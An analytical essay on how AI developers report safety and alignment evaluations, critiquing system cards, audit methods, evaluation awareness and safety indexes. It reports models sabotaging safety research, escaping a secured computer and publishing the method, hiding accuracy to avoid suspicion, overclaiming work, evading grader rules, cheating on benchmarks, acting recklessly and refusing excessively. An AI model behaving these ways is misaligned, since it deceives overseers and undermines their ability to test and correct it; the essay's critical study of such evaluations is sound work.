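In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran two websites tracking AI companies' safety work, closely read the reports on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests concerned dangerous abilities, mainly help with biological weapons and hacking, rather than alignment. But the companies used the test results to judge that the risk was acceptable, much as they do with alignment. Stein-Perlman concluded that the results mostly didn't support these judgments.

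Many of the scores were high, and the companies rarely explained what score would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI reported four biology tests, and its model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and it didn't explain how the scores led to that judgment. Google DeepMind gave results on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant, or which tests its verdict on Sonnet 4 depended on. OpenAI's research agent solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI concluded that its models didn't do well enough on them to be dangerous.

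When a developer sets a danger threshold before testing, the result can count against the company. If it has said that a score of 60% would be dangerous, it can't call a model that scores 70% safe without contradicting itself. Without a stated threshold, it can call the model safe at 70% and again at 80%.

Stein-Perlman also suspected that some scores were too low because the companies hadn't got the best out of their models. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an older Claude model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic noted that the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Neither gap implies dishonesty, but a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to do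 well.

An unexplained verdict can still be right, since staff may have had good reasons that they left out, but the reports did leave out a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored the o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4 reports against STREAM, a list of 23 things that a report on a chemical or biological test should contain. For any one test, OpenAI's report met at most about half of the criteria that applied, even counting partial credit. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 and Google's at most 5 of 19. Yet 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one of the three companies, so they could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another.

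Within months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged in later reports that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and argued instead that their safeguards made release acceptable. Stein-Perlman found decent evidence for this at OpenAI and especially at Anthropic, almost none at Google DeepMind, and dubious evidence at xAI, whose model answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin.

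By June 2026 Anthropic was also more candid about close judgments. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to make novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." That is more useful than the conclusion alone, though a reader still can't tell what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite one.

### The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

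Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, on June 9, 2026, with a system card more than 300 pages long. Researchers led by Michael Riegler at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and understated how serious some safety regressions were.

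Simula lists three ways in which Mythos 5 was worse than older models. It was more likely to compromise safety research, more vulnerable to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working), and worse at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all three, but in Simula's view it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula considers this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

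The prompt injection results support the charge best. Anthropic opens that part of the card by calling Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model." Three of its four sets of results support this. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model on general release. Mythos 5 also did far better than Opus 4.8 in coding and in operating a computer. But in web browsing, with the safeguards then in use, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.8. Anthropic had built stronger safeguards that cut the rate for Mythos 5 to zero and planned to deploy them, but had not yet done so.

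The card's executive summary covers coding, computer use and the record result on Gray Swan's benchmark, but omits browsing. Later in the card, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks, such as that benchmark, can give "a false sense of security."

Simula's summary of the safety research finding needs correcting. It says a model was "about seven times more likely" to compromise such research but omits a key condition of the test, the same fault Simula finds in Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, got this result by giving each model a record of work in which it had apparently already begun sabotaging the research, then checking whether it carried on. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, Claude Mythos Preview 2%, and two Opus models 1%. When AISI gave Mythos 5 the same sort of task without the earlier sabotage, it never sabotaged anything.

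AISI called the increase noteworthy but said its own test was substantially limited. Anthropic mentions the tendency about 100 pages into the card, in its list of key alignment findings, but not in the executive summary. It adds that it doesn't consider the tendency "fully novel or actively dangerous."

Anthropic reports the self-harm regression on the first page of the summary, so Simula's description of a quiet disclosure doesn't fit this case. Anthropic adds that changing the instructions it gives the model in its Claude app largely dealt with the problem, and that it was working on a fix in training.

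Simula also objects to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling the user. The original card disclosed it, but most people who use a model have never opened its system card. A reader's quotation from Anthropic's first version describes limits on requests to help build rival frontier models and states that they "will not be visible to the user." Two days later Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to an Opus model and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

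Another example, which Simula's summary doesn't mention, is the word "still" in Anthropic's executive summary, where Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions." The word suggests an old problem that hasn't quite gone away. But in the detailed results, Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Opus 4.8 and its actions did wider damage, which Anthropic calls an "apparent regression." The behavior was rare, at 1–2% of sessions, even in a test that staff had built to provoke it.

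Each shorter version of the results is also a little more favorable. In the executive summary, Anthropic rates Mythos 5's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. In the launch post, Anthropic writes that the level of misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8," and leaves out the comparison with Mythos Preview. The word "low" also has little support, because the scores behind it come from an automated audit. Anthropic explains in the card that these scores depend heavily on which scenarios its staff chose and are useful mainly for comparing models.

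Anthropic had tried to guard against such criticism. Before publication, it gave Claude Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked whether the alignment section left out or misrepresented anything important. The model judged the section fair, and Anthropic published the review, remarking that its tone was slightly too warm. But a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and the review covered only the alignment section, while the weakest claim about prompt injection is in another section. Anthropic was blunter in the next card, in September, writing in the opening summary that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

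### OpenAI's documents

Simula reports that comparable regressions appear in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and calls the pattern industry-wide. This half of its finding is less well supported, because the summary names none of the OpenAI regressions. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration of the model's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

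An outsider may not know which model a score belongs to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for systems called gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that OpenAI's programming interface offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and that the card doesn't match these versions to the systems it scores. A tester who gets a different score can't tell whether OpenAI measured badly or has since changed the model.

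Anthropic's best results are hard to check for other reasons. Simula found that several depend on in-house test software, very large computing budgets, or settings that the public can't use, and that OpenAI and Google do much the same. Even AISI relied on non-public access to make its tests of Mythos 5 realistic. Verdicts, such as a statement that a model poses low risk, are even harder to check than scores. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that an outsider evaluating such a statement needs to know the scope and method of the tests, the scoring criteria and the testers' qualifications, but that developers typically describe the method vaguely and have their own staff carry it out.

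### One pass out of five

The browsing results show how a true headline can mislead, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a developer has five safety tests, and a badly aligned model passes any one of them 30% of the time. If the results are independent, the model fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Therefore:

P(at least one pass) = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A developer that picks its headline after seeing the results can truthfully announce a pass for 83% of its bad models.

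Suppose a well-aligned model passes each test 90% of the time, and a reader starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be well aligned or not. If everyone had agreed in advance which test would count, a pass would raise the reader's confidence that the model is well aligned from 50% to 75%. If the developer chose which pass to announce, the same announcement should raise it only to about 55%.

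A developer could write the same headline whether the model passed only one of the five tests or at least four. If a reader sees all five results and the announced pass was the only one, their confidence that the model is good should fall to about 0.1%, because a bad model produces that pattern 36% of the time and a good one almost never does. If the model passed at least four, their confidence should rise to about 97%.

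Real tests overlap in what they miss, which reduces the effect. If all five missed the same problems, a bad model would pass all of them or none, and its chance of a flattering result would fall back to 30%.

Leaving a bad result out of the document is much more serious than leaving it out of the summary, because readers can't correct for a result that was never printed. Anthropic left the browsing result out of the summary but printed it on page 97, where readers could find it. Anthropic also stopped reporting the part of Gray Swan's benchmark in which the user is the attacker, explaining that the section was about attacks by third parties. That reason is sensible, but readers can't tell whether the missing numbers were good or bad.

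### Two indexes built on public documents

Few people will read 300 pages, so two groups read the documents and publish grades. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and added survey responses from five of the companies. The experts graded the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

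*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, covering topics from training data to the effects of a model in use. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it publishes enough information.

| Company | Safety index, overall (maximum 4.3) | Safety index, existential safety | Transparency index (maximum 100) |
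|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 31 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | not scored |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 18 |

Existential safety is the domain closest to alignment. It covers a company's strategy for controlling very capable systems, its monitoring of its own models, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The experts found no credible plan at any of the nine companies. They also complained that the companies' safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, an objection Stein-Perlman had made a year earlier.

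The transparency index has a very different leader, IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the project's three editions. Writer followed with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Amazon scored 39, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last place. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because Wan and colleagues had changed the indicators and made several harder to meet. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and that the team had to compile Anthropic's itself. Some of the decline did reflect less disclosure. Meta, whose score dropped by 29 points, published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

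Neither index shows whether a developer's self-assessment is true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful," so an exaggerated claim would tend to raise a company's grade. The institute also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little. In the transparency index, a company can earn a point for clearly describing a bad test, so IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that its models are better aligned than Anthropic's. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of risk, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

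In the safety index, companies also earn credit toward their information-sharing grade for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call the institute organized to prohibit superintelligence. A company could decline to endorse the call and still be fully open about its models.

The grades also date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Anthropic published the card that Simula examined.

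### The penalty for openness

Suppose two developers' models each have 20 serious flaws. One developer publishes 15 of them and the other publishes 3. A critic who counts published flaws will judge the first developer five times worse, though the models are equally bad and the first developer has been far more useful to the public.

A critic can find a regression only if the developer has published the same measurement twice. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI was the first developer to report in a routine system card how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor catch bad behavior. It did so for GPT-5.4 Thinking, then disclosed a notable decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning could be monitored. Critics could not hold that decline against OpenAI if it had never started measuring. They also can't easily tell whether rivals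 are doing better, because Anthropic publishes figures under similar names but defines them differently.

Simula's analysis has the same problem. Simula faults Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about test material that had leaked into its training data, a criticism that can only apply to a company that once disclosed them. Yet Simula also finds that Anthropic still discloses more about such leaks than OpenAI or Google.

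A lack of information can look like a good record. When the safety index's experts assessed how companies treat whistleblowers, some found too little information to evaluate DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. All three still got an F for governance, but a reader who only counts scandals would rank them above OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

It is fairer to compare developers on the same test, count a missing result against the company, and give some credit when a developer reports a flaw before anyone else finds it. That credit shouldn't extend to the developer's summary of its results. Anthropic's summary of its prompt injection tables didn't mention browsing, and it could have done so while disclosing just as much.

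## Falling misalignment scores as evidence of progress

The strongest claim of measured progress on alignment comes from Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Leike argues that Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months of 2025, and that the problem as a whole increasingly looks solvable.

Early in 2025, Leike was nervous because developers were expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. One fear was that this would produce deceptive models with goals of their own, and the first signs were bad. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in tests, its o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception, though Anthropic removed most of it before release. Leike wrote a worried internal memo and has since said it "didn't age well."

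Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, did much better in Anthropic's automated audits than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved further in November. Leike reports that OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and rates GPT-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.5. Agentic misalignment, such as blackmail, fell to "essentially 0." The methods were fairly simple: examples for the model to imitate, practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the system that assigns rewards in training.

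Even a perfect score on a misalignment test leaves the model's true failure rate uncertain. A model that behaves well in 1,000 independent trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, because a model that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar situations in real use.

Leike also says that the harder part of alignment remains unsolved. Today's work is alignment "on easy mode," because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike plans to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and have it work on the harder problem. But the team made little progress in 2025 on tasks where good work is hard to define, which include alignment research.

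Other researchers share this reservation. In Transformer's article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability. The article also describes people who have become much calmer, including David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research agency, whose estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction fell from 40–50% to 5–8%.

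### How the audit produces a score

Anthropic described its audit in detail in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It has five steps.

1. Staff describe a situation in which a model might misbehave. Anthropic had about 1,150 of these scenarios, mostly written by hand. In one, the model works as a shopping assistant for an illegal online marketplace.
2. An auditing model turns the description into a conversation. It writes the assistant's standing instructions, plays the user, and can invent tools and their results. It can also write lines in the target's name to see whether the target carries on in the same way, or rewind and try something else.
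3. The target, which is the model under test, responds. As the marketplace's assistant, Mythos Preview refused to buy weapons-grade uranium, then refused to draft a message to the seller.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it, up to a maximum of 10, on several dozen dimensions such as deception, flattery and reckless use of tools.
5. Anthropic averages the scores over about 2,300 investigations of each target.

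The broadest dimension, "misaligned behavior," covers both helping people do harm and doing unwanted things unprompted. Its score can therefore fall because a model gets better at refusing harmful requests, even if the model is still as likely to ignore an honest user's instructions.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose each session is scored from 1 (harmless) to 10 (the worst possible). Model A scores 3 in 100 of its 1,000 sessions and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. Model B scores 10 in ten of its 1,000 sessions and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.09. Model B has the better average, but most people would rather give Model A access to their computer.

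### What outsiders can rerun

Anthropic has released a free tool called Petri that works in much the same way. Anyone who pays for access to the models can choose an auditor, a judge and a target, and run all five steps. Anthropic itself used Petri 2.0 to compare Mythos Preview with other developers' models.

| | Internal audit of Mythos Preview | Comparison using Petri 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | About 1,150, private | A smaller public set |
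| Auditors | Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards; Mythos Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 |
| Judges | The same two models | Claude Opus 4.6; Gemini 3.1 Pro; GPT-5.4 |
| Tools | Simulated, plus real ones on isolated computers | Simulated only |
| Investigations per target | About 2,300 | 362 |
| Version of Mythos Preview | Final | Much earlier |

An outsider could have rerun the Petri comparison for every released model, but not for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. No outsider can rerun the internal audit, because it needs the private scenarios and the modified auditor, and some sessions use copies of Anthropic's own code. Anthropic keeps the scenarios private so that they don't leak into training data, where later models could learn to recognize them. That is a good reason, but outsiders still have to rely on the company for the results of the more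 demanding of the two tests.

Leike's claim about 2025 is easier to check because it concerns models that Anthropic released. While Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both remain available, anyone can run Petri on them and see whether the scores move in the direction he reported.

### Evaluation awareness

A falling score might mean only that models have become better at spotting tests. Leike's best evidence against this comes from work on Opus 4.5, when the team removed a set of training data that was causing a lot of evaluation awareness. If awareness had been hiding bad behavior, more of that behavior should then have appeared. Instead, the finished model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect on scores, but a small one compared with their improvement, and declines to extend this conclusion to other developers' models.

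This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team changed something and saw what followed. It still isn't a clean experiment, because removing the data also removed whatever else the model would have learned from it, and other changes to the model may have improved its behavior in the meantime.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has run a more direct experiment. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, describes it in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers deleted the parts of its reasoning that mentioned a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. The effect was clear but only partial, and Hobbhahn wasn't sure why.

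Models can also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with a method that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In the uranium scenario, the model's written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the descriptions mentioned a "safety evaluation context."

How common this was depends on the unit counted. Some form of awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Silent awareness appeared in about 29% of separate conversations and in most complete investigations, though some of those investigations ended with a debriefing that mentioned evaluation openly. In the card's summary, Anthropic describes the 29% as a share of "transcripts," which a reader could easily take to mean complete investigations. In a sample of ordinary coding work inside the company, the method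 flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns.

Anthropic then tried to suppress Mythos Preview's awareness that it was being tested. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described a test, took the difference between the recordings, and pushed the model's activity away from that difference during the audit. Misbehavior rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with misuse, while its deception scores rose only slightly. Mythos Preview still behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. The comparison favored Opus 4.6, so the result is fairly reassuring.

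However, the experiment used an early version of the model and left out the most realistic scenarios. Anthropic also has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real. Anthropic relies more on records of real use by its staff, which contain no test for the model to detect. But ordinary work rarely puts a model under the kind of pressure that the audit does.

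Evaluation awareness is also becoming more common. cheema notes that it appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. (The 29% for Mythos Preview came from a different method.) In the Petri comparison, Claude models voiced suspicion of a test more often than other developers' models, so part of their lead could come from recognizing Petri. Other developers' models show the problem too. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and had the highest rate of voiced awareness that Apollo had seen.

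A model can also be wrong about what is a test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs of a government cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behavior as evidence even when a model treats the situation as fake in its reasoning.

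### Training toward the measure

A team that trained a model directly on its own audit would get an excellent score but learn very little from it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it.

Anthropic says it doesn't train on its audits. When an audit or real use exposes a problem, staff build a small separate test that reproduces it, try fixes against that test, and take the training data from a third source. The fix for blackmail took several months and used data very unlike the blackmail test. Anthropic also left some known problems alone because it didn't understand their causes well enough, though a company that cared only about its scores would have trained them away. One such problem was models leaking information, without being asked, to expose wrongdoing.

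But audit results still influence training indirectly, and Anthropic acknowledges that frequently adjusting a model against a test can have much the same effect as training on it. Suppose 30% of attempted fixes cure a problem, 30% only stop it from appearing in the audit, and 40% do nothing. A team that keeps trying fixes until the problem disappears from the audit will almost always succeed, but only half of the fixes it keeps will be cures.

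A technical error also let the software that assigned rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach a model to leave out the bad parts, and investigators rely on that reasoning. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but judges there is a low overall risk that training spoiled its alignment tests.

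### Claude judging Claude

In the internal audit, Claude models wrote the conversations and scored them. Anthropic used to give both jobs to an older model, to make it harder for a model to favor its own work. But Mythos Preview was much better at drawing out bad behavior, so Anthropic ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview auditing itself. The two runs differed in detail but showed the same overall trends, and Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favored itself.

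This is weak evidence against a bias that all Claude models share. The Petri comparison is more convincing because two of its three judges came from OpenAI and Google, and the early version of Mythos Preview still ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading audit and training transcripts, some chosen at random, and found few important cases that the automatic scoring had missed.

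Outright collusion between models seems unlikely on this evidence, but shared blind spots are more plausible. In Anthropic's test, the system that monitors training for cheating caught about 90% of the tricks, but it didn't reliably catch a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. A model with the same weakness could also accept confident wrong answers when used as a judge. Leike writes that Claude now does most of the team's transcript reading. A commenter on his essay objects that closely related models will make the same subtle errors, with nobody independent to correct them.

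### Situations the audit doesn't stage

Anthropic has tested its auditing methods four times on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. The auditors caught the misaligned models in the first three exercises, though in related work an automated auditor with no human help identified only seven of ten planted quirks. In the fourth exercise, the model put bugs into code only after working through several sessions that shared one memory file. Anthropic reports that the audit missed this behavior, though the company's monitoring of real use detected it. Anthropic's staff don't currently use models under those conditions, but if they started to, the old audit score would be a poor guide.

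Anthropic has widened its audit. Auditors can now give the model being tested real tools on an isolated computer and have it continue recorded sessions in which earlier models behaved recklessly. The recordings introduce a small bias, because a new model that is equally reckless in different situations will look safer than it is. Anthropic pointed this out and doesn't think it changed the results much.

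### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

Long working sessions, which auditors find hard to simulate, mattered a great deal for Mythos Preview. In its April system card, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far on "essentially every dimension we can measure," but added that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

Anthropic explains this by comparing models to mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but may put clients in more danger because they hire experienced guides for harder climbs. A more capable model can likewise do more damage when it goes wrong. Its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people supervise it less because it usually does well.

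The effect can be large. In a hypothetical example, an old model does 1,000 unsupervised tasks a month and does something reckless in 1% of them. Each mistake costs $100, for a total of $1,000. A new model is reckless in only 0.2% of tasks, so its owners give it 10,000 tasks a month and access to more important systems, where each mistake costs $5,000. Its 20 mistakes cost $100,000, which is 100 times as much as the old model's, even though its rate of reckless behavior is one-fifth as high.

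For the first time, Anthropic had set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before letting the model work as an agent on internal systems. A team ran about a dozen kinds of check, including a larger audit and a test that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated. It found some faults, such as a tendency to claim work the model hadn't done, but no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The team recommended going ahead, and internal use began on February 24.

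The most worrying behavior appeared only afterward. In one exercise, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, it came across the answer to a problem by a forbidden route and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be suspiciously accurate. When a researcher asked it to stop one test run, it stopped everyone else's too. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model.

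Anthropic gives several reasons why 24 hours of testing missed all this. The auditor couldn't convincingly fake very long sessions, few people had access to the model during the window, and the deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Rare behavior also shows up only in large numbers of transcripts. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 sessions, an audit of 2,300 sessions has about a 79% chance of missing it.

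Anthropic reports that even the versions behind the worst incidents looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every test of the model's inclinations. A reader who had seen only those results would have expected internal use to go better than it had with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also reported exceptions to the "best-aligned" description. In outside tests like those AISI later ran on Mythos 5, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue apparent sabotage already under way. Early versions of Mythos Preview were also more aggressive than other Claude models in a simulated business competition.

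### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks "aligned" is the wrong word. Mowshowitz reproduces his argument in *Claude Mythos*, along with replies from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the system card. Soares argues that earlier versions' strategic thinking toward unwanted actions was a warning sign, because it suggested that machinery nobody understands was driving the model. Such machinery might steer the model toward roughly what people want while it is weak, but toward something strange once it is stronger. In Soares's view, Anthropic trained the model until the warning sign disappeared and then announced that it was especially well aligned.

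Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, makes the same point with an analogy. The cleverest candidate in imperial China's civil service examination would probably have written the best essays on Confucian ethics, whatever his own morals, because working out what an examiner wants to read takes intelligence.

Thomas replied that the card was fairly clear about how inadequate current methods would be for a superintelligent system, and that earlier drafts had been blunter. But Thomas also disagreed with Soares on the substance, and only partly agreed that nobody knows what goes on inside these models or that a modest change in a model's options could radically change its behavior.

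Anthropic's own findings partly support each side. One training task did not allow the model to use macros (small automated scripts). The model used them anyway and added a meaningless line to its code stating that it had used none. Readings from inside the model described the line as a signal to potential checkers, though the model wrote nothing about being graded. This looks a lot like Yudkowsky's candidate. But Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a hidden goal of its own. In the cases Anthropic investigated, the bad behavior seemed to be a way of finishing the assigned task.

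The fix was also less superficial than Soares suggests. Anthropic added training tasks that penalized reckless shortcuts, but it didn't copy the situations in which staff had seen the worst behavior. If behavior in those situations improved, the training had generalized beyond the cases it included. But no audit of a present model can test the prediction about much more capable models. "Our best scores so far on alignment tests" would still have been a more accurate description than "best-aligned."

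Mowshowitz is closer to Soares's view than Thomas is, but finds Soares too demanding. He accepts Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview but expects the audit to become less informative, because a sufficiently capable model could pass it with fairly simple strategies.

### The models since

Scores have moved up and down since Leike's essay. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely overall as Opus 4.5, but more often in some ways. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 in April. In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview, and in July it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. Anthropic then reported a "slight regression" in overall misaligned behavior with Mythos 5.1. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 beat its predecessor on most measures, but Anthropic found it a little more willing to follow harmful instructions from a developer.

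Anthropic presents the audit scores mainly as charts, and it keeps changing the scenarios, tools and auditors. Scores within one system card are comparable, but a comparison across cards would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

Individual measures can also worsen while the general trend improves. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in September, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so some of the change may be a side effect of reducing needless refusals.

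Anthropic announced its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) and still rates the model's misalignment risk as low. On an unfinished outside benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a loophole, and peralice tentatively concludes that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, most of the drop in cheating on the benchmark reflects better recognition of traps.

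The closest comparisons for OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the same kind of test come from Anthropic. These include Leike's remark about GPT-5.2, the Petri results, and Anthropic's June report that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how its rivals rank, though the public tool and outside judges make the Petri ranking harder to bias. OpenAI's figures on monitoring its models' reasoning don't show how often those models misbehave, because a model that is easy to monitor may still misbehave often.

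## How the models behaved in outside tests and real use

Anthropic's rankings of its rivals are easier to trust when those rivals also test Anthropic's models, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2025. The two companies ran their internal alignment tests on each other's released models and published the results together that August.

### When rivals test each other

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with the four models ChatGPT then used: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models so that filters wouldn't interrupt the tests.

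The Claude models were best at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly ahead of o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. On tests of scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering than when it couldn't.

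Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Each company published results that favored its competitor, which makes those results more believable, and neither could choose which tests its own models faced. But a rival's tests have their own biases. To test how well Claude followed standing instructions, OpenAI used hostile prompts that people had found by probing OpenAI's models. An attack fitted to one model's weaknesses will often work less well on another, so Claude's better result is weak evidence. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.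 OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions and against treating the results as rates of misbehavior in the real world.

A rival has a motive to look for faults that a model's developer would rather not find. But in this exercise, each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave it a reason to soften its criticism. Two companies that train models in similar ways may also overlook the same problems. The results dated quickly too, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time they were published.

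### Gray Swan's cheating test

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan is the security company behind the prompt injection benchmark in Anthropic's system card. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools, cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios.

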